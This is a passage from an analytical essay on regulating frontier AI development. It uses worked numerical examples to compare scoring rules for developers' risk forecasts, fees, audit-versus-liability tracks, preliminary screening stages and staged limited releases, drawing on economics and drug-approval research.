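The government can take the money back only if it discovers what the auditor missed. Bova et al. accept that this requires it to monitor AI companies and incidents itself. The government might learn about a missed danger only after the model had done harm, or never. In the simulations, the benefits also weaken when there are only ten AI companies, and the real market for the most capable models may be even smaller.

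Bova et al. also compared private auditors with a government that audited companies directly and was equally good at detection. The government deterred more unsafe conduct, but it also slowed companies down in cases where society would have preferred them to take the risk. This favours private auditors when the risks are low. In the model, that advantage matters much less when outsiders would bear large harms, because overregulation is then much less of a concern.

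A company that runs tests can also be captured without falsifying any results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The paper mainly examines whether evaluators should keep test questions secret, but an appendix models an evaluator that depends on developers for money. This evaluator sells developers extra attempts at a test and publishes the best result, and paying developers learn early how a new test will weight different abilities. Dave and colleagues cite a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena ranking site before releasing Llama 4.

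The simulation had 30 runs in which developers, investors and the regulator followed fixed rules, and two in which language models made the decisions. In the two runs with language models, selling access widened the gap between published scores and how well the products met customers' needs by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale where developers' starting abilities ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. One developer gained 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety.

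Market concentration rose under fixed rules and fell with language models, a difference Dave and colleagues call only suggestive. Two runs can't establish the size of any effect. One would expect the wider gap from publishing the best of several attempts, so it adds little independent evidence that capture is a serious problem in practice.

Dave and colleagues also report that a group of outside evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and rechecking some of their work. Researchers tested this approach on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

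### Scoring forecasts after the run

An application to train a model contains forecasts, and the regulator can compare them with what happens. Suppose that the developer doesn't know whether its run is dangerous and reports a probability *q* that it is. After training, a review finds the truth, and the developer pays a penalty of

*K*(*q* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. *K* is the stake, the most that a completely wrong forecast can cost.

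Suppose that the true risk is 30 percent and the developer says 5 percent. Its expected penalty is

0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.2725

times the stake. If it had said 30 percent, the figure would have been 0.21, and no other answer would have done better. So if the forecast had no effect on approval, even a small stake would make honesty the best policy.

But the regulator approves a run only if the reported risk is at most 20 percent. A developer that honestly reports 30 percent is refused and gets 0, because the run never happens and there is no outcome to compare with its forecast. If it reports 5 percent instead, it gets the approval and expects a payoff of 100 − 0.2725*K*. The stake *K* must exceed 367 to make this false report unprofitable.

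Even that isn't enough, because the developer can tell a smaller lie. If it reports a risk just under 20 percent, it still gets approval and its expected penalty is only 0.22 times the stake, so the regulator would need a stake of about 455 to deter it. A stake that large would be hard on some honest developers. One with a true risk of 10 percent would expect to pay 41, and would still apply because its expected gain is still 59. But in the one case in ten where the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would owe 369 despite having forecast the risk correctly.

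The score also does little to deter developers from understating very small risks. If a developer reports a 1 percent risk as 0.1 percent, its expected penalty rises by less than 0.04 at a stake of 455. For a disaster that could kill many people, the difference between those two risks might decide whether the run should go ahead. Regulators would have to use a rule that punishes confident mistakes more severely, but what a firm can pay would then limit the penalties.

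Refusals also distort the regulator's records, because it sees outcomes only for developers that forecast a low risk. A company that honestly reports high risks can't build a record of being right. The regulator could approve a few of the refused runs at random to see how they turn out. It would lose an average of 5 on each run with a 30 percent risk (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5), and much more if the developer has said that danger is almost certain.

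*Certified Safe* would require developers to forecast intermediate results, and it would be safer for the regulator to approve runs in stages and score those forecasts. The regulator could let even a pessimistic developer continue to an early checkpoint, where the model is probably still too weak to be dangerous, and compare the model's test scores with the forecast. It would get several results from each run without waiting for a disaster. But the developer controls the training and often the tests, so it can make a low forecast come true by putting little effort into finding out what the model can do. The regulator would need to run the checkpoint tests itself or audit them.

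## Rules that make developers sort themselves by risk

A regulator can learn from what a developer chooses as well as from what it reports. A self-selection rule sets terms under which safe and dangerous developers choose differently, which reveals which are which. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the classic case in 1976, in which insurers can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones. If insurers sell full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, accident-prone customers buy full cover because they expect to claim often, and careful customers buy the cheaper policy. Careful customers would have liked full cover too, but insurers can identify them because they go without it.

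Under a self-selection rule, the regulator writes the terms and the developer then chooses. Economists call this screening, but it differs from a preliminary screening stage, in which officials examine the applications themselves. It also differs from signalling, where the informed side acts first, as the used-car sellers did when they bought certificates.

### Who applies

A developer's simplest choice is whether to apply for approval. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) imagine drug firms that know whether their drugs work. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of ineffective drugs pass it by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same firm expects to earn $50 million, so it applies. If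 there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and 80 percent of effective drugs pass, then 56 percent of the drugs approved in the second case don't work, even though the trial is the same in both cases.

Let *f* be the share of bad products that pass, *V* the value of approval and *C* the cost of applying, which the firm loses if the regulator refuses. A firm that knows its product is bad stays away if

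*fV* < *C*, or *f* < *C*/*V*.

In the $1 billion case, the test may pass at most 1 percent of ineffective drugs.

An application cost can make a poor test useful. In the running example, suppose a test passes 90 percent of safe runs and 60 percent of dangerous ones. If everyone applies, 63 safe runs and 18 dangerous ones pass. A passing run is then safe with probability 0.78, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the regulator refuses them all. Now suppose the regulator charges a nonrefundable fee of 75. A safe developer expects 90 − 75 = 15 and applies, while a dangerous one expects 60 − 75 = −15 and doesn't. The regulator approves 63 safe runs and earns 6.3 per potential applicant, compared with 4 from reviewing every application.

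The fee has to depend on what approval is worth to each company. With a fee of 75, a large developer that values approval at 200 will apply with a dangerous run, because it expects 120 − 75 = 45. A small developer with a safe run that values approval at 80 won't apply, because it expects 72 − 75 = −3.

Suppose that a frontier model is worth $10 billion to its developer, and that an application costs $10 million in testing and paperwork. To deter developers of dangerous models from applying, the test can then pass no more than one such model in 1,000. If it passed 5 percent of them, applying would have to cost more than $500 million. It would be hard to establish that a test was strict enough, because nobody has thousands of dangerous models to try it on. If developers need approval only for release, training costs add a little deterrence. A developer that knew in advance that its model would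 be dangerous would weigh the cost of training it against the chance of approval. But a developer that discovers the danger after training has already spent that money, so the cost no longer discourages it from applying.

Drug regulation has the same weakness at very high prizes. Bates and colleagues calculated what a firm could expect from putting a known placebo through three simplified versions of the FDA's procedures, with trial costs of $50 million:

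| Standard of evidence | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

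The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the firm's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

Bates and colleagues propose letting the firm choose how strict a test to take, with a higher cap on its profit for a stricter test. If the trial costs $10 million, the cap could be $100 million for a test that passes 10 percent of ineffective drugs, $1 billion for a 1 percent test, and $10 billion for a 0.1 percent test. A firm with an ineffective drug expects at most $10 million from any of these, just enough to cover the trial. A firm with an effective drug picks the test whose cap matches its market, so the regulator can set the caps without observing the size of that market.

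They prove that only rules of this kind, under which no bad product is profitable, protect a regulator who has no idea how common bad products are. Under any other rule, the regulator would do better to approve nothing if bad products were common enough. For AI, though, a cap on profit wouldn't necessarily limit the damage, because a single customer or a thief could use a model to do enormous harm before the developer had earned much from it.

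### When strict standards keep good products away

In 2007, Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting published a model of drug approval in which a firm decides how much to experiment and whether to submit its product. The regulator knows less than the firm and can only accept or veto what it receives. The regulator's mistakes therefore depend partly on the firms, and the cost of experiments changes the balance between false approvals and false refusals. This matters if the same application cost is trivial for one developer and serious for another. If a test passes 10 percent of dangerous runs and an approval is worth 100, submitting a dangerous run returns 10 on average, so a company that can apply for 5 will submit one and a company that has to spend 15 won't. A pass from the second company is therefore better evidence of safety.

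In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let firms choose how large a trial to run. They show that there is a critical standard at which a firm whose product is exactly as good as existing ones breaks even by applying. At any stricter standard, only firms with better products apply, so tightening the test further prevents no false approvals and only deters firms with good products. The regulator's best standard is therefore never stricter than the critical one, and it may be looser if false refusals do enough harm.

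A regulator could easily misjudge the effect of loosening a strict test from its own files, because they don't include the good products that firms never submit. Hossain and colleagues show that loosening the test can even increase the share of good applicants that fail, because the easier test attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones, and these often fail. The regulator might think the change had made things worse, although it was now approving more good products.

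They use rough public figures on costs and revenues to estimate the critical threshold for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. By their estimates, the usual 5 percent threshold is about right for a drug with median revenue in each group. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10 and 20 percent, so a 5 percent rule may be keeping useful but less profitable drugs off the market. The estimates show that the 5 percent threshold is consistent with the model, but they aren't based on observations of firms deciding whether to apply.

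Bates and colleagues worry that standards are already too loose for the most profitable drugs, partly because they count only the cost of a cheap final trial. Hossain and colleagues include fixed development costs, which have a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs. A firm with an abandoned drug has already paid for development, so the lower figure seems better for judging whether it would bluff. Hossain and colleagues reply, in effect, that an ineffective drug would rarely earn tens of billions because doctors and patients would find out. This is less reassuring for AI, because a model can work well for its customers and still be dangerous to everyone else.

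### Developers that are unsure of their own risk

These calculations assume that the firm knows whether its product is good enough to approve. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) study applicants that know only the probability that their product is good enough. The regulator announces its test first, and the decision to apply then limits how much an applicant can doubt its product.

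In the running example, suppose that a test passes every safe run and 10 percent of dangerous ones, and that the developer thinks its run is dangerous with probability *d*. It expects to pass with probability 1 − 0.9*d*, so it will pay a fee of *F* if

100(1 − 0.9*d*) ≥ *F*, or *d* ≤ (100 − *F*)/90.

A fee of 11 deters developers that are certain their runs are dangerous, but a developer that is 98 percent sure still applies. A fee of 36 deters every developer that puts the probability of danger above about 71 percent. If a developer at that limit passes the test, its run has an 80 percent chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The regulator therefore needs a fee more than three times as high when developers are uncertain as when they are certain.

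Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit and also allow for risk-averse firms. A risk-averse firm needs better odds before it will pay for a trial, so its application is stronger evidence. Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists it among the problems of frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Because the fee can only sort developers by what they believe about their risk, a founder who puts the danger at 10 percent when it is 80 percent will pay it without hesitation.

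### A choice between two tracks

Regulators can also offer developers a choice of rules. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026), Fryer writes that regulators often can't observe a firm's costs, motives or daily conduct. He reports that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing on merit, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. He proposes a menu of regulatory tracks designed so that firms reveal their risk by the track they choose.

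A menu of this kind could offer two tracks, again with illustrative numbers. Track A costs the developer 5 and includes an audit that catches 90 percent of dangerous runs. A developer that fails the audit loses its approval and pays a fine of 400. Track B has no audit, but the developer is liable for any harm and can expect to pay an average of 10 for a safe run and 60 for a dangerous one.

| Developer's expected payoff | Track A | Track B |
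| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe run | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Dangerous run | 10 − 360 − 5 = −355 | 100 − 60 = 40 |

Safe developers choose A and dangerous ones choose B. A much less accurate audit would also work. If it catches a share *a* of dangerous runs, a dangerous developer expects 95 − 500*a* from track A, which is less than 40 when *a* is above 0.11. Even with no fine, an audit that caught more than 55 percent would keep dangerous developers out of track A.

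False alarms are a bigger problem. If the audit wrongly fails a share *e* of safe runs, a safe developer expects 95 − 500*e* from track A. It switches to track B once *e* exceeds 1 percent, because track A is only slightly better for it even without false alarms. The menu therefore still works if the audit misses almost nine dangerous runs in ten, but not if it wrongly fails two safe runs in a hundred. Lowering the fine to 50 would raise the limit on false alarms to about 3 percent, but the audit would then have to catch at least 37 percent of dangerous runs.

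### What the second track allows

In this example, the regulator learns which runs are dangerous but still approves all 100 applications, including the 30 dangerous ones. Its payoff is −5 per application before audit costs, the same as if it had approved everyone without asking.

The regulator could close track B. A dangerous developer would then get −355 from track A and nothing from staying away, so it would stay away. But that would leave only an audit backed by a fine, with no menu of tracks. The regulator could instead keep track B and make developers on it pay more than 100 on average for a dangerous run, which would also deter dangerous developers.

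The menu is more useful if the regulator can attach conditions. Suppose that track B also requires safeguards that cost the developer 30 and turn the regulator's loss of 40 from a dangerous run into a gain of 5. Dangerous developers still choose B, which is now worth 10 to them. The regulator earns 7 from the safe runs and 1.5 from the dangerous ones, or 8.5 per application before audit costs. That is more than the 7 it could earn with full information if it could only approve or refuse. Such safeguards probably exist for a biased hiring algorithm, and a court can compensate an applicant who was unfairly rejected, but it can't do the same after a catastrophe.

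A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, and that limit can stop the menu from sorting developers. Suppose a disaster causes 600 in damages and has a probability of one in ten after a dangerous run and one in 60 after a safe one, which gives the expected liabilities of 60 and 10. If the company can pay only 300, these fall to 30 and 5, and track B is worth 95 to a safe developer, the same as track A. If the company can pay less than 300, safe developers join the dangerous ones on track B, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

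Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, gives other reasons why liability may deter too little, including the race for market share and the hope of a government bailout. He favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. Premiums would make a developer pay for the danger before a disaster, while it still had the money. But to set the premiums, the insurer would have to distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones, which is the problem Rothschild and Stiglitz began with.

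Some American commentators have gone further and used liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause but rejects the argument against regulation. The menu is a reason to agree with him, since track B sorts developers only because track A is also offered.

The menu also works badly when developers are unsure of their own risk. A developer that thinks its run is dangerous with probability *d* expects 95 − 450*d* from track A and 90 − 50*d* from track B, so it prefers A only if *d* is below 1.25 percent. A developer that knows no more than the regulator puts *d* at 30 percent, so it expects −40 from track A and 75 from track B. Most developers with only a forecast would probably choose track B, including many whose runs would turn out to be safe. Even with no fine,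 a developer would prefer track A only if *d* were below 12.5 percent.

### Requirements that no menu can enforce

So far, each run has been either safe or dangerous. Real rules set requirements on how a model behaves, and how a regulator defines them can determine whether any self-selection rule will work. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can test a model's outputs but can't look inside it. A provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results, much as in Bates and colleagues' scheme. The regulator wants all providers that break the requirement to stay out because they can't expect to recover the fee, and all providers that meet it to have a licence worth more than the fee. Singh and colleagues call this the perfect market outcome.

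They prove that some set of licences achieves it if and only if the non-compliant patterns of test results form a credal set, which is a set that is closed and convex. Closed means in practice that a model exactly on the limit counts as non-compliant, and convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is itself non-compliant.

Suppose that a regulator requires a model to give harmful help on fewer than 20 percent of test questions about biology and on fewer than 20 percent of those about computer security. A provider has two models, and both fail:

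| | Harmful answers, biology | Harmful answers, computer security | Meets both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model G | 30% | 0% | No |
| Model H | 0% | 30% | No |
| G or H at random for each question | 15% | 15% | Yes |

The provider passes by tossing a coin for each question, without improving either model. It gives as many harmful answers as before across the two subjects combined.

Redesigning the licence can't prevent this. The expected value of a licence for the mixture is the average of its values for G and H. If providers of G and providers of H value every licence at no more than the fee, so does a provider of the mixture. So does an honest provider whose single model scores 15 percent on each subject, because its test results look the same as the mixture's. The regulator must therefore either turn away some compliant providers or admit some non-compliant ones.

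Checklists, which a provider fails by failing any item, often have this defect. Singh and colleagues point out that even when each item would be enforceable alone, the combination usually isn't. Rules about a model's worst performance on any group of people can have the same defect. By contrast, a regulator can enforce a limit on a single average, because mixing two models that exceed the limit can't produce an average below it.

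Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. In the example, a model would then pass only if its two percentages added up to less than 20, so an honest provider with 11 percent on each would have to stay out. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average. If it required the average of the two percentages to be below 20, it would admit models G and H, despite their 30 percent rates in one subject.

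Their experiments illustrate the theory on a small scale. In a simulation, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, while one that also prohibited mixtures did not. In another experiment, the regulator wanted to keep out image classifiers that identified birds by the background of the photograph. The entry fee was 15 and the largest licence was worth 250. As test results accumulated, the licence grew to the maximum for a classifier trained to rely less on backgrounds, while an ordinary classifier couldn't earn back the fee. Singh and colleagues did not test frontier models or dangerous abilities.

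The theorem applies to regulators that judge models only by their outputs. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could test G and H separately, or forbid random switching between them. It could also question whether an average rate is the right measure for a severe danger. If each request for help with a pathogen has an independent 15 percent chance of a harmful answer, a user who asks the mixed service ten times has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one.

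## Whether a preliminary screening stage leaves the regulator better off

A regulator can do fewer full reviews by starting with a quick, cheap check and refusing the applications that fail it. Whether this preliminary screening is worthwhile depends on how many full reviews it saves, what the check costs, and how many safe runs it turns away by mistake.

Let *p* be the share of safe runs and *G* the value of a safe run to the regulator. A full review costs *c* and is always accurate. The check costs *k*, fails a share *m* of the safe runs, and passes a share *f* of the dangerous ones.

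Reviewing every application in full yields *pG* − *c*. If the regulator runs the check first, it pays *k* for every application and *c* only for those that pass. It still approves no dangerous runs, but it loses the safe runs that failed the check. Its payoff is

*p*(1 − *m*)*G* − *k* − *c*[*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

This is higher than *pG* − *c* if

*c*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*] > *k* + *pmG*.

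The expression in square brackets is the share of applications that fail the check, so the left side is the amount saved on full reviews. The right side is the cost of the check plus the lost value of the safe runs that fail it.

### Four cases

In the running example, *c* is 3 and *G* is 10. Suppose the check costs 0.5, wrongly fails 5 percent of safe runs and wrongly passes 40 percent of dangerous ones. What the check lets through differs in the last two rows of the table.

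| Case | Payoff from full review of everything | Payoff with the preliminary stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of runs are safe | 4 | 3.80 |
| 30% of runs are safe | 0 | 0.66 |
| 30% are safe, and developers tailor their submissions so that 90% of dangerous runs pass | 0 | −0.40 |
| 70% are safe, and the stage is an unchecked questionnaire that everyone passes | 4 | 3.5 |

When 70 runs in 100 are safe, 18 dangerous runs and 3.5 safe ones fail the check. The regulator saves 64.5 on reviews, but it spends 50 on checks and loses 35 from the safe runs that fail, so it is 20.5 worse off. Each check would have to cost less than about 0.3 to be worth running.

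When only 30 runs are safe, 42 dangerous runs and 1.5 safe ones fail the check. The saving rises to 130.5 and the loss from safe runs falls to 15, so the regulator gains 65.5. The check is better for the regulator than both full review and refusing everyone when between 22 and 60 percent of runs are safe. A regulator therefore needs a rough idea of how common dangerous runs are to tell whether a preliminary stage will help.

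The gain from screening disappears if too many developers with dangerous runs learn to pass it. If 30 percent of runs are safe, the stage loses money once more than about 71 percent of dangerous runs get through. A full review that never errs would still catch these runs, so their developers have a reason to tailor their submissions only if the full review sometimes fails, if the regulator approves some applications without one, or if passing the screening is useful in itself, for example to impress investors.

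The questionnaire is cheap talk, and adding more rounds of unchecked questions wouldn't change that. It screens out no applicants, so the regulator just pays 0.5 more per application.

### Imperfect reviews, deterrence and queues

If the full review can make mistakes, a preliminary check may be worth having even when most runs are safe. Suppose the review wrongly approves 20 percent of the dangerous runs it examines, and 70 of every 100 runs are safe. If every run is reviewed, 6 dangerous ones are approved and the payoff is 1.6 per application. If the check's mistakes are independent of the review's, only 2.4 dangerous runs pass both stages and the payoff rises to 2.8. But if the 6 dangerous runs that the review wrongly approves also pass the check, the check saves some reviews without preventing any false approvals, and the payoff is 1.4, lower than with no check. A check is therefore more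 useful if it tests something the full review doesn't than if it is a shorter version of that review.

The stage can also change who applies. Suppose that preparing an application costs a developer 10. If there is only a full review with a 20 percent error rate, a dangerous developer expects to gain 20 from applying, which exceeds the cost, so it applies. If an independent check comes first, the expected gain falls to 8 and the developer doesn't apply. The regulator then receives only safe applications and earns 4.3 per potential applicant. To keep dangerous developers away, however, it has to keep running both stages even though every applicant is now safe. The same commitment problem arose with audits.

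An extra stage may deter safe developers too, because it takes time and paperwork. In the case with 30 safe runs in 100, the regulator's whole gain disappears if 11 of the 30 safe developers decide not to apply.

The comparison so far assumes that the regulator can carry out as many reviews as it likes at a cost of 3 each. Suppose it has staff for only 50 reviews per 100 applications, and that 70 of the runs are safe. If it picks 50 at random, it approves 35 safe runs and earns 2 per application. If it runs the preliminary check first and picks from those that pass, it approves about 42 and earns 2.24. With these numbers, the preliminary stage is worthwhile if the regulator can do between about 34 and 95 reviews per 100 applications. A shortage of reviewers is therefore probably a better argument for the stage than the cost of reviews.

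The regulator could also approve the 28.5 applications that passed the check but never got a review. A run that passes is safe with probability 0.85, just above the threshold of 0.8, so this would add another 0.67 per application. It would also let 4.4 dangerous runs through and give every dangerous developer a good reason to study the check.

Developers can learn about the check by failing it. If a developer may revise its application and try again, and each attempt is independent, a dangerous run has a 64 percent chance of passing within two attempts and 78 percent within three. Repeated checks also use more of the regulator's resources. If 30 in 100 runs are safe, the regulator's gain of 0.66 shrinks to 0.03 with two attempts and becomes a loss of 0.39 with three. Limiting resubmissions would help, but it would leave the 5 percent of safe developers that fail by bad luck with no remedy.

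### Tests taken one after another

A developer that faces several tests in sequence can prepare for each one separately. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) studies applicants who can change their characteristics between tests and don't have to keep satisfying a test after passing it. They can change just enough to pass the first test, then change again for the second, which can be easier than satisfying both at once.

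For example, in the discussion of enforceable requirements, Model G gave too many harmful answers about biology and Model H gave too many about computer security. If the preliminary stage tests only biology and the full review tests only security, a developer with both models can pass by submitting H to the first and G to the second, even though neither model meets both limits. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the same version at both stages and repeating some of the early tests in the full review.

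Even when nobody adapts, adding a stage can make selection less accurate. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, imagine a government that has enough preventive medicine for 5 percent of the population and wants to treat those at highest risk. Risk ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a quick test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 either way. The government can treat the 5 percent with the highest scores, or it can give the top 10 percent a second test, with an error of up to 0.2, and treat the higher-scoring half.

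The second procedure adds a more accurate test, but on these assumptions the average risk of the people treated falls slightly, from about 0.925 to 0.922. For the second test to rule anyone out, the government has to lower the bar on the first. This lets in lower-risk people, some of whom then score high on the second test by luck. Lagziel and Lehrer find that the effect reverses when the government can treat most people (more than 70 percent in this example), and that selection becomes almost perfect as the number of stages grows very large.

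The loss is small here, and arises because the second stage does not use the first score. An examiner who kept both scores could always rely on the first alone, and so would do at least as well as with a single test. A regulator that forwards an application for full review should therefore include the preliminary results.

### A first stage that produces evidence

So far, the preliminary stage has only sorted applications, but it can also reveal something that neither side knows yet. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, studies a developer with a finished algorithm that may harm people other than its users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, neither persuades the other, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. In the first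 of two periods, the developer can release the algorithm to a limited number of users, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. The more people use it, the more likely the test is to produce information, and everyone sees the results.

Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that a firm causes others. If the regulator charges for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. If the regulator charges in advance for the harm it expects, the right tax in the first period depends on the developer's private beliefs, because an optimistic developer expects more from a test and wants a larger test. Asking the developer about its beliefs doesn't help, because it would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

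A simplified numerical example shows where the tax goes wrong. Suppose each user pays the developer 10, which is what the algorithm is worth to them. The harm to others is either 0 or 30 per user, and society thinks both equally likely, so the average harm is 15. A test on a share *s* of the population reveals the true harm with probability √*s*. The two periods count equally, and in the second, the regulator taxes away all the revenue unless the test has shown the algorithm to be harmless.

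Society expects to lose 5 for each person in the test. If a share *s* of the population takes part, the test has a √*s* chance of revealing the truth, and half the time the truth is that everyone can safely have something worth 10. The test is therefore worth 5√*s* − 5*s* per person in the population, which is highest when *s* is 25 percent. The table shows how large a test developers with different beliefs would choose under each of two taxes per first-period user and under a simple limit.

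| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Tax of 15 | Tax of 19 | Limit of 25% of the population, no first-period tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the same as society's) | 25% | 8% | 25% |
| 40% | 36% | 11% | 25% |
| 10% | 81% | 25% | 25% |

The limit gives the right size of test for every developer, because each would like to sell to at least as many people as the limit allows, so they all sell to exactly that number. No single tax gives the right size for every developer.

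From this, Guerreiro and colleagues derive a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise, it permits a test of limited size and uses the results to decide between general release and withdrawal. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, judged by society's beliefs. The regulator doesn't have to commit to the policy in advance, because at each stage it does what it then wants. Audits of honest developers did require commitment, because the regulator always had a reason to cancel them.

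Even when beliefs are private, the best tax on each licence sold leads to the right second-period decision. It falls short only on the size of the test. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues show that a different tax would work as well as the limit. It would confiscate all revenue from any developer that departed from the right number of users, so it would in effect be a regulatory limit.

### When the two stages stop working

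The result depends on the regulator being able to reverse the first release. If it can't, the test has no value for the later decision, and the best policy is to allow algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published for anyone to copy.

The number of users also has to be a good measure of the potential harm. In the running example, suppose that a limited release always reveals whether the model is dangerous, but exposes the public to a share *h* of the harm from a dangerous run. Ignoring benefits during the test, the regulator earns 7 − 12*h* per application, or 6.88 if *h* is 1 percent. The limited release is better than a full review of every application as long as *h* is below 25 percent. But if a single user in the test could build a weapon, or a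 thief could steal the weights, *h* might be close to 1 and the payoff close to −5, about the same as approving everyone.

Other assumptions matter less but could still change the policy in practice. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed cost of running a test. With that cost included, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released, and the developer and the regulator would disagree about which ones. A developer more cautious than the regulator might also choose a test smaller than the limit, and an upper limit can't require a larger one.

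The most important assumption for this subject is that the developer has no secret knowledge of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues say that beta testing in their model doesn't separate types of developer, because the differences in belief are honest disagreements. They add that liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages. So their theorem doesn't apply to a developer that already knows its model is dangerous. A limited release could still expose such a developer, provided the regulator, not the company, decided who took part and what they measured.

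Some companies already restrict early releases without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, under which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before a wider release. In their model, developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily, but they either test on more people than society would choose or skip the test when society would want one.

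### Why the 2023 version recommended liability

In the original version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead found that regulatory approval was not enough. They found that mandatory testing combined with liability for harm would come close to the best outcome, even if developers could pay only limited damages. Developers wouldn't need permission to release an algorithm after testing it.

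In that model, the developer also chose how novel its algorithm would be, and more novel algorithms carried more uncertainty. A regulator that could only approve or reject the finished product couldn't stop the developer from designing something too risky. Liability could, because it made the developer consider the harm while choosing the design. Everyone also agreed on the odds of harm, so the developer expected to pay the right amount for it.

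Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had already switched to the two-stage policy. In the later versions, the algorithm exists from the start, so novelty is no longer a choice, and the developer is more optimistic than society, so liability no longer gives it the right incentives. The two conclusions are compatible because they apply to different cases. But a regulator may well face optimistic developers who are also deciding what to build, and neither result covers that case.

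Approval before training looks more like the 2023 model, since the developer is still choosing how ambitious to be. That paper also covers algorithms that nobody can test or withdraw. For those, a correctly set ceiling on novelty was enough to reach the best outcome. When testing was possible, the ceiling was not enough, because developers still had too little reason to test or to withdraw a harmful product.

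### Drug trials in phases

Drug firms usually test a new drug on a small group of people before running larger trials. Like a limited release, each phase produces new evidence while exposing few people to harm, and a firm that gets bad results can stop before paying for the largest trial.

The chance to stop early can attract applicants that a single large test would deter. Suppose a developer thinks its run has a 30 percent chance of being safe, approval is worth 100, and a conclusive test costs 35. It expects 30 − 35 = −5, so it doesn't apply. If it can instead start with a test that costs 5 and fails half the dangerous runs and no safe ones, then take a conclusive test that costs 30, it has a 65 percent chance of reaching the second test. It now expects 30 − 5 − 19.5 = 5.5, so it applies. To make the single test attractive, the regulator would have to refund nearly half its cost to developers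 that pass.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) combines both ideas. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows how well the drug works. The firm chooses the size of each trial and may quit at any time, and the regulator promises to refund a share of the costs if it approves the drug. In simulations based on public data about antibiotics, this scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35 percent compared with standard non-sequential trials. That figure is an estimate, since no regulator has tried the scheme on real firms.

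The scheme also deals with applicants that stop testing at a convenient moment. After each trial, the regulator calculates an e-value, which is larger when the results would be less likely if the drug were ineffective. It multiplies the e-values together and approves the drug once the product is large enough. Suppose half of patients recover with the existing treatment, and the regulator will accept a 5 percent chance of approving a drug that does no better. The product then has to reach 20. A trial in which 14 of 20 patients recover has an e-value of about 4.9 under Artola Velasco and colleagues' formula. A second trial with the same result brings the product to 24, so the regulator approves the drug. If only 11 of 20 had recovered in the second trial, the product would have fallen to about 1.2, and that bad result would still have counted after the firm's next trial.

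The 5 percent limit holds no matter how many trials the firm runs or when it stops, as long as every result is included in the calculation. A staged scheme for AI would therefore need a reliable record of all tests. If a dangerous ability appears only late in training, an early phase is also less informative than one in a drug trial, where the small first group takes the actual drug.

### Compute thresholds as a first filter

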